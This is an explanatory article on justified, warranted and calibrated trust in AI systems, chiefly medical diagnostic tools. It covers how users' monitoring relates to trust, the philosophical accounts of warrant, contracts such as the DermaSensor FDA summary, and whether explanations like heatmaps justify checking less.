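# Justified and warranted trust in AI: when explanations let users rely on a system with less monitoring

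## What trust, reliance and monitoring mean

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). The central question is when a person may reasonably act on an AI system's output without checking it first. This is hardest to answer when users cannot see how a system reaches its results, as with the neural networks that read medical scans. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for making such results understandable, and they often argue that this will lead people to trust AI systems more. Experiments testing this claim have produced conflicting results. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) suspect that this is partly because researchers measure different things and call them all trust.

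*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses a diagnostic system to help decide whether a chest X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob asks the system for a prediction and then either acts on it or goes by his own reading. If he acts on it, he relies on the system. Ferrario uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance, which is acting on the supposition that something will behave in a certain way. Reliance requires no warm feeling, or even belief. People rely on a microwave door to open, and a sailor who doubts the tide table but casts off by it anyway is relying on it too.

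To a first approximation, trust is reliance with little or no monitoring, usually together with a belief that the system is up to the job. Monitoring is the effort a user puts into finding out whether the system has done what they rely on it to do, and into stepping in if it has not. A user called Bob, for example, consults the system's documentation, compares each prediction with the latest research and interrupts colleagues on their rounds for a second opinion before he acts. He has also had a data engineer build him an interface that shows the model's retraining schedule. His colleagues trust the same system more, because they are about as good as he is at following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, but do so with far less effort.

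Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do the stated task, which here is to read this hospital's chest X-rays to a stated accuracy. That ability doesn't depend on whether Bob worries about every scan or his colleagues accept the system's predictions without checking them.

### Why trust and monitoring pull against each other

The idea that monitoring is opposed to trust comes from philosophers thinking about people. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who trusts another person to drive the car straight home after work, but then secretly follows the whole way to make sure. It is natural to conclude that the follower no longer trusts the driver. Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay shaped the modern debate, likened trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. In later work, which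 Ferrario quotes, she wrote that trusting means using less supervision and fewer audits, so whoever adds more of them shows less trust. Ferrario finds the same opposition in the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta and the philosopher Arnon Keren.

Onora O'Neill, cited in Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), observed that trust becomes redundant once an outcome is certain. This helps explain why trust and monitoring are opposed, since thorough checking brings a user close to certainty. A physician who rereads every scan from scratch has little need to trust the system. Mariarosaria Taddeo extended the idea to digital settings with her notion of "e-trust" between artificial agents. The trusting agent saves effort because it neither performs the task nor supervises the agent that does.

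Some precautions are compatible with trust. Parents who lend a teenager the car and buy extra insurance still trust the teenager, but parents who follow the car do not, because they are trying to prevent something from going wrong rather than limit the damage if it does. Similarly, a hospital can insure itself against misdiagnosis and still trust its diagnostic system, but having a second reader check every scan is monitoring. A little checking is also compatible with trust, though philosophers have not settled how much is too much.

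*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) separates the belief that a system is good from the absence of checking. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something for a given goal, with no plan to gather or process further information about whether it can deliver. It requires no belief, as when a small child trusts its mother or a tourist follows a stranger's hand gestures to the hotel. Reflective trust is the belief, which may be false, that the other party is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it unchecked. Paradigmatic trust combines simple and reflective trust, and is probably what most people mean by the word.

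| Form | Willing to rely without further checks | Believes the system trustworthy | A physician who... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trust only | Yes | No | acts on the prediction because the ward is full and there is no time to look into it |
| Reflective trust only | No | Yes | accepts that the evidence for the system is good and checks every scan anyway |
| Paradigmatic trust | Yes | Yes | knows the evidence and acts on the prediction |
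| No trust | No | No | doubts the system and checks whatever it produces |

Bob has only reflective trust. When his colleagues tease him about his habits, he acknowledges the evidence that the system is accurate but replies that you can never be too sure.

One person can also trust the same system in different ways for different goals. In an example from Ferrario and colleagues, a data scientist has paradigmatic trust in a model's predictions because she helped to design it, but only simple trust that it will serve her client's business, which she can't judge. They suspect that some end users have only simple trust in the whole product, because learning enough to judge it would take too much effort, or at best a weak belief based on the company's reputation. They offer no data for this psychological hypothesis, but it does show why we can infer little about the grounds for someone's trust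 from the fact that they trust a system. The notions of justified and warranted trust address those grounds.

### Attitude and behaviour

Psychologists tend to start elsewhere. John Lee and Katrina See, in an influential 2004 article on automation, defined trust as an attitude: the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, for them, is behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues urge XAI researchers to keep to that division, because the two call for different instruments. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers ask about it, for instance with a twelve-item questionnaire whose answers they add up or average. Reliance they can watch. One common measure, weight of advice, takes a person's estimate before and after they see the system's:

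weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who guesses a price of 100, sees the system's figure of 200 and changes their guess to 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the system's figure and 1 if they adopt it.

Two experiments show how easily measures of trust and reliance get confused. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, and reported that heatmaps and example-based explanations increased trust, by which they meant how often people went along with the machine. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues gave people different interfaces to a university admissions algorithm. Participants understood the algorithm better when the interface revealed its inner workings, but their trust, measured on a survey scale, did not change. These results don't necessarily conflict,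 because the first study measured reliance and the second measured self-reported trust. But the tasks also differed, so the two studies don't prove that confusion between measures explains the mixed record.

An experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues gives more direct evidence that people's trust in a system does not always predict whether they rely on it. Participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, confidence in one's own judgement and the risks of the task also affect whether people rely on a system.

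A questionnaire measures felt trust, the confidence that a user reports or experiences, and a count of accepted predictions measures reliance. Neither measures monitoring, and Bob and his quicker colleagues would have the same count of accepted predictions. A study of whether explanations let people check less therefore has to measure the checking too.

### Can anyone trust an AI system?

In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the reasoning behind this charge in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. According to this argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral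 obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" can apply to them.

The argument depends mainly on its opening premise, which Hatherley (2020) defends in *Limits of trust in medical AI* with two cases. A thief who has noticed that a homeowner leaves at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again so that he can burgle the house. A man in chronic pain makes an appointment with the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. Both rely on another person, but only the patient seems to trust the person he relies on. According to the theories that Hatherley surveys, the difference is that the patient counts on the doctor's goodwill, her concern for his interests, or her obligation to him. A diagnostic system has none of these, so on these theories people can rely on it, as they rely on the sun to rise, but cannot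 trust it. When it misses a fatal illness, people blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

Ryan reaches the same conclusion by dividing trust into five components. People can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but it cannot betray them and has no motive of the right sort. Disappointment is the fitting response when reliance fails, as when a lift breaks down. Ryan concedes that AI fits a "rational" account, which treats trust as a prediction about performance, but denies that such a prediction amounts to trust. He also worries that calling a machine trustworthy may let the people who built and deployed it disown their responsibility.

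Ferrario and colleagues reject the premise that trust requires motives in the trusted party. In their model, to trust something is to rely on it without further checking, so a physician can trust a diagnostic system as fully as a colleague. The model also distinguishes trust from mere reliance, which, as Zanotti and colleagues point out, is hard to do in purely rational accounts. The physician merely relies on the system while he keeps testing it and revising his view of it, and trusts it once he stops and just uses it. This definition has an odd consequence for Hatherley's burglar. If he quits watching the house and simply turns up on Monday, he counts as trusting the homeowner to be out.

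People do talk this way about things without motives, and Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* takes the talk seriously. Nguyen argues that to trust something is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. This involves a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will perform and a disposition to deflect questions about whether to accept this. An experienced climber trusts the rope and gives it no thought, while a worried novice halfway up the wall relies on the same rope just as completely but does not yet trust it. The climber's trust can't be explained as trust in the manufacturer, because a climber with an old rope needs to know what that particular rope has been through, and the maker's good intentions cannot settle that. People also report feeling betrayed by the ground after an earthquake and by their own failing memory, which Nguyen explains by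 saying that they had made these things part of their own agency. He presents this as another kind of trust alongside the kind that involves goodwill, not as a replacement for it.

On Nguyen's account, an unquestioning attitude can result from a good deal of questioning, as when a climber decides to trust a rope because it has held so many times before. The attitude also concerns particular outputs. A memory researcher can spend her working day on the failings of human memory and still trust her own, as long as she does not question what she remembers eating for breakfast. A physician could likewise read critical studies of the diagnostic system in the evening and trust it on the ward the next morning. Nguyen's account differs from simple trust in the case of a physician who worries about every prediction but is too rushed to look into any of them. He has simple trust because he plans no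 further checks, but he does not trust the system in Nguyen's sense because he is still questioning it.

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion take an intermediate position, which still ties trustworthiness to obligation but does not require goodwill. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they hold that an AI system's obligations come from its functions, both those its designers intended and those it acquired through a history of success, and that the system is trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to fulfil those obligations. *Trustworthy AI* points out that drivers think they trust a nearly new, well-kept car and distrust a neighbour's wreck, so anyone who believes people cannot trust or distrust a car must explain why all these drivers are mistaken. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* explains such talk as a metaphor that is really about the people who design or use the tool.

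Much of this disagreement is about what the word "trust" should mean. Hatherley and Ryan accept that people can rely on AI systems and that some systems are more reliable than others. Their arguments don't rule out relying on the more reliable systems with less checking, which is all the low-monitoring definition requires. Their point about responsibility holds under any definition of trust, because an AI system cannot be held responsible for missing a tumour, so some person or institution must be.

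### Trust as a quantity

Six years after the three-part model, Ferrario proposed a way around the quarrel. Following Taddeo, he treats trust as a property of reliance, much as speed is a property of movement. Any reliance involves some trust, and the useful question is how much. Trust falls as monitoring increases and rises with what the user expects to gain from the system's success, which depends on the user's confidence that it will succeed. Confidence has to be included because institutions often fix the amount of monitoring. If Bob's hospital requires him to run a set of checks and record his reasons, he cannot monitor less than that, but his trust can still grow as he learns more about the system.

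Ferrario wants reliance to be appropriate, so that users follow correct outputs and reject incorrect ones; efficient, so that they waste no effort in doing so; and calibrated, so that the system's real capabilities cause the reliance. Trust measures only efficiency, so more trust is not always better. Explanations may reduce the need for monitoring, but reading one takes effort and so counts as monitoring itself. Ferrario sketches an experiment to study this effect by comparing, over repeated use, a standard system with one that also generates explanations. The explanations might lower trust at first, while physicians work through them, and raise it later if the physicians come to think that less checking is necessary.

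The proposal is still largely a framework. Ferrario acknowledges that researchers have yet to validate it systematically and that it needs a better account of how users form their confidence. The second gap is serious because a slick interface could raise a physician's confidence, and with it their level of trust, as much as a careful look at the error rates would. Only the proposal's calibration requirement distinguishes the two cases.

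### Kinds of explanation

Users can have grounds to trust a system because of how it behaves or how it reasons. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* calls these two kinds of trustworthiness external and internal. Explanations concern the internal kind. They are information about why a system produced a given output, but types of explanation differ considerably in what a physician can learn from them.

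Some models, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds up points for age, fever and oxygen level, are simple enough that a physician can follow every step from the patient's data to the result. Such a model is its own explanation, but the steps may still not make sense. Ferrario and colleagues borrow a distinction from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas between inscrutable models, which people cannot understand even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive models, which people can understand but which rely on statistical relationships that defy intuition.

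Deep neural networks are inscrutable in this sense, so developers use methods that approximate the model from outside. One method colours the regions of an X-ray that seem to have affected the prediction most. Another fits a small, readable model to the network's behaviour on cases close to the one at hand. Both give the physician a simplified description of the network, which may be inaccurate.

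Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. If a physician asks one why it suggested pneumonia, it generates reasons by the same process that generated the suggestion. Those reasons may match the computation behind the answer, or they may only resemble what doctors usually write to support a diagnosis of pneumonia.

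## The standard: trust that is both justified and warranted

One physician might stop checking a diagnostic system because it reads X-rays accurately, and another because its screens look professional. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it and unwarranted if something else does. It uses the term "contract" for the stated job that a user trusts the system to do. If the system became worse at that job, the first physician would trust it less, but the second would not.

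Jacovi and colleagues illustrate unwarranted trust with the example of a graphical interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a polished interface often accompanies a good model without making it better. If someone quietly degraded the model but left the interface alone, users who trusted the system for its looks would keep trusting it. Their trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is excellent. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues found that an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

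Users with unwarranted trust in a good system get good results for as long as it stays good. Jacovi and colleagues still consider trust ethically desirable only if it is warranted. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, think this is too extreme, because unwarranted trust can sometimes benefit everyone concerned. A novice clinician who follows an excellent system because he likes its design may well do better than he would alone. But he would follow a bad system just as readily, so his patients have no protection if the developer releases a faulty update.

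### What Plantinga meant by warrant

Many philosophers associate the word "warrant" with Alvin Plantinga, who used it for whatever distinguishes knowledge from merely true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* gives his account as roughly four conditions. The believer's mental faculties must work properly, aim at truth, and operate in the sort of environment they were designed for, and the beliefs they form there must be highly likely to be true.

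These conditions are meant to exclude beliefs that are true by accident. In one of Plantinga's examples, an ageing forest ranger can no longer hear his wind chimes but occasionally hallucinates their sound. During one hallucination he concludes that the wind is blowing, and it happens to be. His belief lacks warrant in Plantinga's sense, and it would also fail a causal test because the wind did not cause it.

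A belief can be warranted in one of the two senses but not the other, as in the case of Sam, whose brain lesion gives him mostly false beliefs but also causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. He would not have formed that belief in this way without the lesion. Plantinga denies that Sam knows about his lesion, because the belief results from a malfunction. But the belief is warranted in the sense used by Jacovi and colleagues, which requires only the causal connection. Ferrario and Loi point out that the two senses are still related, because a causal connection distinguishes people who believe a system is trustworthy because it is trustworthy from people who merely happen to be right.

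Other writers use "warranted" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust uses it broadly to include justified, well-grounded and plausible trust. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to single recommendations from a language model. A recommendation has more warrant the more widely it holds up as the user adds detail to the question or moves on to related ones. The causal sense is the most useful for decisions about monitoring, because someone who skips checks needs their trust to fall if the system gets worse.

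### Good reasons

Trust is justified if it rests on good reasons to believe that the system is trustworthy, such as a rigorous trial on similar patients. According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists sometimes call trust between people justified if the trusted person did not betray it, which makes justification depend on the outcome. In the more common philosophical sense, a justified belief can be false. A physician who relies on a convincing trial has good reasons to trust the system, even if the trial later proves fraudulent.

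Trust can be justified without being warranted. Suppose a physician reads a rigorous trial of an AI system and understandably mistakes it for her hospital's, which has almost the same name. By luck, her hospital's system is just as accurate. She has good reasons for a true belief, but her own system's accuracy did nothing to produce that belief, so she would have trusted a bad system just as much. Ferrario and Loi compare such cases to those of Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a true and justified belief may still fall short of knowledge. They consider justified but unwarranted trust of little practical interest, but end by suggesting that the public's trust in AI may be of this kind, because a valid indicator such as a brand's reputation can justify trust without warranting it. For example, a brand may keep its good reputation after its products get worse.

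Trust can also be warranted without being justified. Suppose a physician's confidence in a system rises and falls with its success rate without his realising it. His trust is warranted because he would trust the system less if it got worse, but it is not justified because he has kept no tally, read no trials and can cite only a feeling. Ferrario and Loi give the example of a physician who stops validating predictions because a new feature lets him view summary statistics of the training data. This physician lacks a good reason to stop, but it is less clear that his trust is warranted, because a developer could add the same feature to a poor system.

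Whether the physician who trusts the system because of a feeling lacks justification depends on a wider dispute. Internalists hold that justification depends only on a person's mental states, while externalists allow other facts to matter, such as whether the process that produced the belief is reliable. An externalist could say that the physician's feeling justifies his trust because the feeling is reliable. Ferrario and Loi intend their account to work with either view. A hospital still has a practical motive to prefer reasons that its staff can state, such as the results of a trial, because colleagues cannot examine a feeling.

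### Calibration

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See describe such failures in terms of calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

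Trust can be calibrated without being warranted, though many researchers treat the two as the same thing, including Jacovi and colleagues and Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 studies. Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's reliability, and this can happen without any causal connection between the two. For example, a physician who has 90% confidence in every device in the hospital is calibrated about a system that is right 90% of the time. But his trust is neither justified nor warranted, because he has no reasons for it and would trust a system that was right half the time just as much.

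Trust could match quality across a whole market and still be unwarranted. If larger budgets always improved models and interfaces equally, users who judged systems by their interfaces would have well-calibrated trust. But that trust would not change if one developer's model got worse while its interface stayed the same.

Conversely, warranted trust can be badly calibrated. For example, a physician's confidence in a system might fall from 99% to 95% because the system's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. Her trust responds to the system's quality but is too high both before and after the drop. Justified trust can also be miscalibrated, for instance when a well-run trial overstates a system's accuracy because it happened to include unusually easy cases.

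### When explainability fosters trust

Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability fosters trust in an AI system if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and, because of this belief, leads the user to monitor the system less than they would without an explanation.

In this thesis, "supports" means that the explanations give the user a good reason for the belief and help cause it. The system's trustworthiness must also be a cause of the belief, or the trust would be unwarranted. The belief must then cause the user to check less, by an amount that the belief justifies.

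Explanations can fail to meet these conditions in several ways. A colourful heatmap might impress a physician without giving her a good reason to think the system is accurate. An explanation might give her a good reason but make no difference because a trial had already convinced her. Or it might convince her while the hospital still requires the same checks as before.

The thesis is a proposal about what "explainability fosters trust" should mean, so experiments cannot refute it, but it affects how to read them. For example, the higher acceptance rate in Lai and Tan's experiment does not by itself show trust in this sense, because participants may have had no good reasons to believe in the system and may have checked it just as much. Ferrario and Loi themselves doubt that explanations can foster such trust in a user. They find it more plausible that explanations foster the public's trust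 in the AI-user dyad, meaning the system and its user judged together.

Fostering trust is also only one purpose of explanations. Jacovi and colleagues write that another aim of XAI is to increase users' distrust of untrustworthy systems. An explanation is useful if it leads a physician to abandon a bad system.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) raises a further difficulty. Using an explanation well requires a deliberative attitude, whereas trusting requires an unquestioning one, so a physician who trusts the system is less able to scrutinise its explanations. This matters less if she studies the explanations while learning to use the system and rarely reads them on the ward, but it is a serious problem if her patients' safety depends on her evaluating an explanation each time she uses the system.

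### Four physicians, and one who may not check

Ferrario and Loi illustrate their account with four physicians. For simplicity, they assume that a physician's belief in the system is either both justified and warranted or neither, and that monitoring is either high or low.

| Physician | Justified and warranted belief in the system | Monitoring | Resulting trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Low | Justified and warranted paradigmatic trust |
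| Careful | Yes | High | Reflective trust only |
| Enthusiastic | No | Low | Simple trust, or unwarranted paradigmatic trust |
| Sceptical | No | High | Very little or none |

The trained physician has used the system many times, knows its patterns of error and has discussed its internal logic in depth with the engineers who designed it. If that is why he has stopped checking its predictions, his trust meets the standard. The enthusiastic physician has also stopped checking, but because colleagues spoke well of the system or because its interface is easy to use. On an ordinary day, an observer could not tell them apart, since both accept the system's predictions. The observer would have to ask for their reasons or see how they react when the system gets worse.

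The careful physician finds the system useful but not reliable enough to follow blindly. He believes it does what it promises as long as a skilled physician watches for obvious errors, so his checks make sense. Better evidence might persuade him to check less. Bob, the lung specialist, fits the same row of the table, but he already accepts the evidence and checks anyway.

The sceptical physician started his job a few days ago and has never used the system, so he may be right to have no belief in it yet. He checks its output partly to find out whether it works. Ferrario and Loi suggest that this could be a limiting case of justified and warranted trust, in which the right amount of trust is very low.

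Ferrario and Loi also describe a physician who has read about a system's test performance in an academic journal, and so has a justified and true belief that it is trustworthy. He wants to supervise the system or test its outputs, but his circumstances do not leave him free to do so. Since that is the only reason he does not check, he lacks warranted paradigmatic trust as they define it. A hospital therefore cannot infer from a low number of checks that its physicians trust a system, and it cannot make them trust one by forbidding checks. Such a ban may still be reasonable if the hospital has good evidence for the system, but in that case it is the hospital that trusts the system.

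### How sensitive trust must be

Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted if some theoretically possible change in the system's ability to keep to the contract would change the user's trust. Taken literally, this definition makes almost any trust warranted. Even the enthusiastic physician would lose faith in a system that started to find pneumonia in every healthy medical student. Yet he might not react to any smaller decline, including one that harmed many patients. Jacovi and colleagues also propose an experimental test that measures the level of warrant by how much trust changes. This makes warrant a matter of degree, but it does not establish how much is enough.

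Philosophers have faced a similar problem in defining knowledge. Vardi and Sedoc recount that Robert Nozick asked whether a person would stop believing something in nearby circumstances where it was false. Suppose the contract requires 90% accuracy and the system currently achieves 94%. An update that lowered its accuracy to 88% would be a nearby way to break the contract, while finding pneumonia in everyone would be a remote one. The enthusiastic physician fails Nozick's test because he would keep trusting the system after the update.

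Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson require instead that a belief be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Keith DeRose treats this as a matter of degree, so that a person's position is stronger the further circumstances could change with their belief still matching the truth. None of them defines exactly which circumstances are close enough to the actual ones to count, so a hospital applying their ideas would have to decide which changes are realistic for its own system, such as a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a software update.

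Even an attentive physician would find Nozick's test hard to pass. In 50 scans, a system with 94% accuracy makes three errors on average and a system with 88% accuracy makes six. But if errors occur independently, the worse system has about a 13% chance of making three or fewer, in which case the physician would see nothing unusual. If she withdrew her trust whenever she saw six or more errors in 50 scans, she would also withdraw it about 8% of the time when the system was still 94% accurate. These figures assume that she discovers every error, which she is unlikely to do once she has stopped checking.

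The whole standard faces a problem because justified and warranted trust leads users to monitor a system less, and monitoring is one of the main ways they learn that it has got worse. The less a physician checks, the more the warrant for her trust depends on other people noticing a decline, such as a team that audits a sample of scans and warns the staff. With a good team, her belief in the system could be safe in Sosa's and Williamson's sense even if she would never notice a decline herself.

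Lee and See name three kinds of sensitivity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust matches differences in capability, and it is poor if large changes in capability make little difference to trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time and between situations. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions instead of the system as a whole. A physician needs good resolution mainly around the accuracy at which she should start checking more. She doesn't need to distinguish a system that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, because she should not rely on either without checking.

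People's trust responds to the quality of a system, but unevenly. In the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, users could generally tell more reliable systems from less reliable ones, although in some studies they overrated poor systems and underrated good ones. In one experiment, participants reacted slowly to changes in reliability. They also rated a system that had fallen from perfect reliability to 80% below one that had stayed at 80%, and they did not give improving systems full credit. In another, a single inaccurate system led people to trust similar but independent systems less and to verify them more often. Trust that responds to quality can therefore still lead users to check the wrong system or to check too much.

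### What level of trust is right

Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and three physicians learn of it. The first lowers her confidence in the system's predictions from 99% to 98%, the second from 95% to 85%, and the third from 60% to 50%. The decline lowers all three physicians' trust, but only the second physician's confidence matches the system's accuracy. As Ferrario and Loi observe, a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any specific level of trust. Trust therefore needs to be calibrated as well as warranted.

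Good reasons can help a user decide how much to trust a system if they show how trustworthy it is, not just whether it is. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) takes a reliabilist approach, on which a person's degree of confidence in a system is justified if it results from a reliable way of assessing the system. But even justified confidence does not determine how much to check, because that also depends on how much harm errors would do and how much effort checking takes. A physician could reasonably check every result from a system that finds cancers with 99% accuracy, yet let a system that is right 85% of the time sort scans into folders unchecked, because filing mistakes are easy to fix.

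All these comparisons assume a correct answer against which to judge the system. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the decisions people now use AI for often have no such answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm approaching, whose AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust that the tool would find the shorter path could have been justified, warranted and calibrated and still not have helped, because length was the wrong criterion for choosing a path.

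Benk and Sokol add that calibration presupposes a fixed set of goals and options, whereas people often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI system may influence what they want. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. In medicine, for example, later tests can often settle whether a scan showed pneumonia, but whether a frail patient should have an operation depends partly on what the patient wants, which may change as they talk it over with the doctor. A physician's justified and warranted trust in a system's readings of scans is therefore not grounds for trusting its advice about the operation.

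## Deciding who trusts what, and for which task

A hospital has to settle what an AI system is supposed to do before deciding how closely to check it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, an idea they take from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. They insist that the contract be explicit. "Reads chest X-rays well" is too vague. A usable contract states the task, the population, how many errors of each kind are acceptable and the consequences of those errors.

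### Writing a contract

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a skin lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finished reviewing it in January 2024. The agency's summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.*, contains most of what a contract needs.

The task is to help a physician who is not a dermatologist decide whether to refer a patient to one. The device displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". It is for patients aged 40 and above with a lesion the physician already finds suspicious, so the contract does not cover screening healthy skin. It also does not cover use on palms, soles, ears, scars, tattoos or anything within a centimetre of the eye.

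In the main study of 1,579 lesions, the device flagged 95.5% of the cancers for further investigation but cleared only 20.7% of the other lesions. This means it also flagged about four in five harmless lesions. The developers had seen a similar rate of false alarms while tuning the algorithm. According to the FDA summary, this rate was acceptable because the benefit of finding a skin cancer outweighs the risk of an unnecessary referral.

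A single accuracy figure would hide this choice. Suppose 15 of every 100 suspicious lesions are cancerous. At the rates above, DermaSensor would be right about only 32 of the 100, while a device that always displayed "Monitor" would be right about 85 and miss every cancer.

The population matters because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, a model can do well on cases like those it learned from and badly on cases with unusual features. DermaSensor's training data covered more than a thousand patients, but only 11 were recorded as having one of the two darkest of six skin types. According to the FDA summary, physicians should base referral of suspicious pigmented lesions mainly on their own clinical concern when a patient has any of the three darkest skin types. A physician's grounds for relying on the device could therefore be excellent for one patient and much weaker for another.

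Contracts can cover properties other than accuracy. A hospital might also want a system to protect privacy or treat groups of patients fairly, and each such contract needs its own test. Fairness has several formal measures, such as equal error rates across groups or equal rates of favourable decisions. Jacovi and colleagues note that no system can satisfy all of them, so anyone writing a fairness contract has to choose a measure.

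### A model no better than a coin toss

Jacovi and colleagues show why the wording of a contract matters by imagining a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. Its errors follow a pattern, which an explanation reveals to the user.

Suppose a credit-scoring model is right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is 50%. A loan officer who learns of this difference has a reason to rely on the model for salaried applicants and assess the self-employed herself, even though the model's outputs haven't changed.

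Jacovi and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a system more trustworthy by giving it a capability it lacked. Ferrario and Loi disagree. They argue that the loan officer's new ability to tell good outputs from bad ones at best makes her use of the algorithm more accurate, not the algorithm itself. They add that writing explainability into the contract would not help, because it would assume the disputed claim that explanations make a system trustworthy.

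Much of this disagreement disappears if the contract is specific enough. The model could always meet a contract for 80% accuracy on salaried applicants, but never one for 80% accuracy on all applicants. The explanation showed the loan officer which contract to hold it to. Other information, such as a table of error rates for each group, could have shown this too. Jacovi and colleagues themselves mention calibrated probabilities, which are confidence scores that match how often the model is right.

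### Naming the trustor and the trustee

Ferrario and Loi's objection raises the question of who is trusting what. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust requires risk, and different people run different risks from the same system. If a credit score is wrong, the loan officer may lend to someone who defaults, while an applicant may be refused a loan she deserves or charged too much interest. The two therefore need different contracts with the same model.

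In a hospital, the physician relies on the diagnostic system, and the patient relies on the physician. The patient is therefore trusting the physician and the system together, which Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad. The dyad's error rate may be lower or higher than that of the system alone.

| | When a physician trusts the system | When a patient trusts the dyad |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be reliable | The system's outputs | The diagnoses the physician makes with the system's help |
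| Who sets the required level | The contract for the system | The public and its institutions |
| What less monitoring means | The physician checks fewer outputs | The patient seeks fewer second opinions |

DermaSensor's device alone detected 95.5% of skin cancers. In a separate study, primary care physicians caught 82.0% of cancers unaided and 91.4% with the device. The 91.4% is more relevant to a patient because the FDA does not allow physicians to use the device as the sole basis for a diagnosis.

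Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that other trust relations are possible. A patient might trust the company that built the system, for example, and would then need evidence about the company.

### Why explanations do not let the user check less

Ferrario and Loi question whether explanations can foster a user's trust. Their starting point is that explaining a finished system does not change it. If it misreads one scan in ten, it will still do so when a heatmap accompanies each reading. A physician who wants to know how reliable it is should look at how often it has been right, which developers can measure without explanations.

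When an output looks suspicious, an explanation can still help a physician on the ward decide whether the output is valid or a mistake. But judging outputs this way is itself monitoring, so the explanation cannot also be the reason she no longer needs to monitor the system.

Monitoring also includes checks that explanations don't cover, such as asking colleagues about an output, looking for bias in the training data and analysing past errors. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a justified reduction in monitoring. They accept that some physicians will check less once they have explanations, since their argument is about whether checking less is justified. Those physicians' trust would not count as justified and warranted.

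### The skin lesion

The same explanations may give a patient grounds to trust the dyad. Ferrario and Loi describe an experienced dermatologist who consults a system that classifies images of skin lesions as cancerous or not. On one image, he and the system disagree. He is tempted to follow his own judgement but hesitates, because the system is on average more accurate than physicians with his level of experience.

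He then asks for a heatmap, which highlights pixels far from the lesion. Based on his medical knowledge, he thinks it very unlikely that this part of the image is causally connected to the nature of the lesion, so he rejects the prediction.

The dermatologist has monitored the system closely and trusted it less in this case. But if he can regularly spot such errors, his patients get better diagnoses than the system alone would give them. Ferrario and Loi use this to explain the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it can trust the people who use AI not to trust it completely.

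The dermatologist looked at the explanation only because he disagreed with the system, so he would not have caught an error they both made. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado, whom Ferrario and Loi cite, doubts that physicians can detect the errors of such systems at all. A system can also be right when its explanation looks odd, and a dermatologist who follows this procedure would then replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

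### When the dyad beats the system

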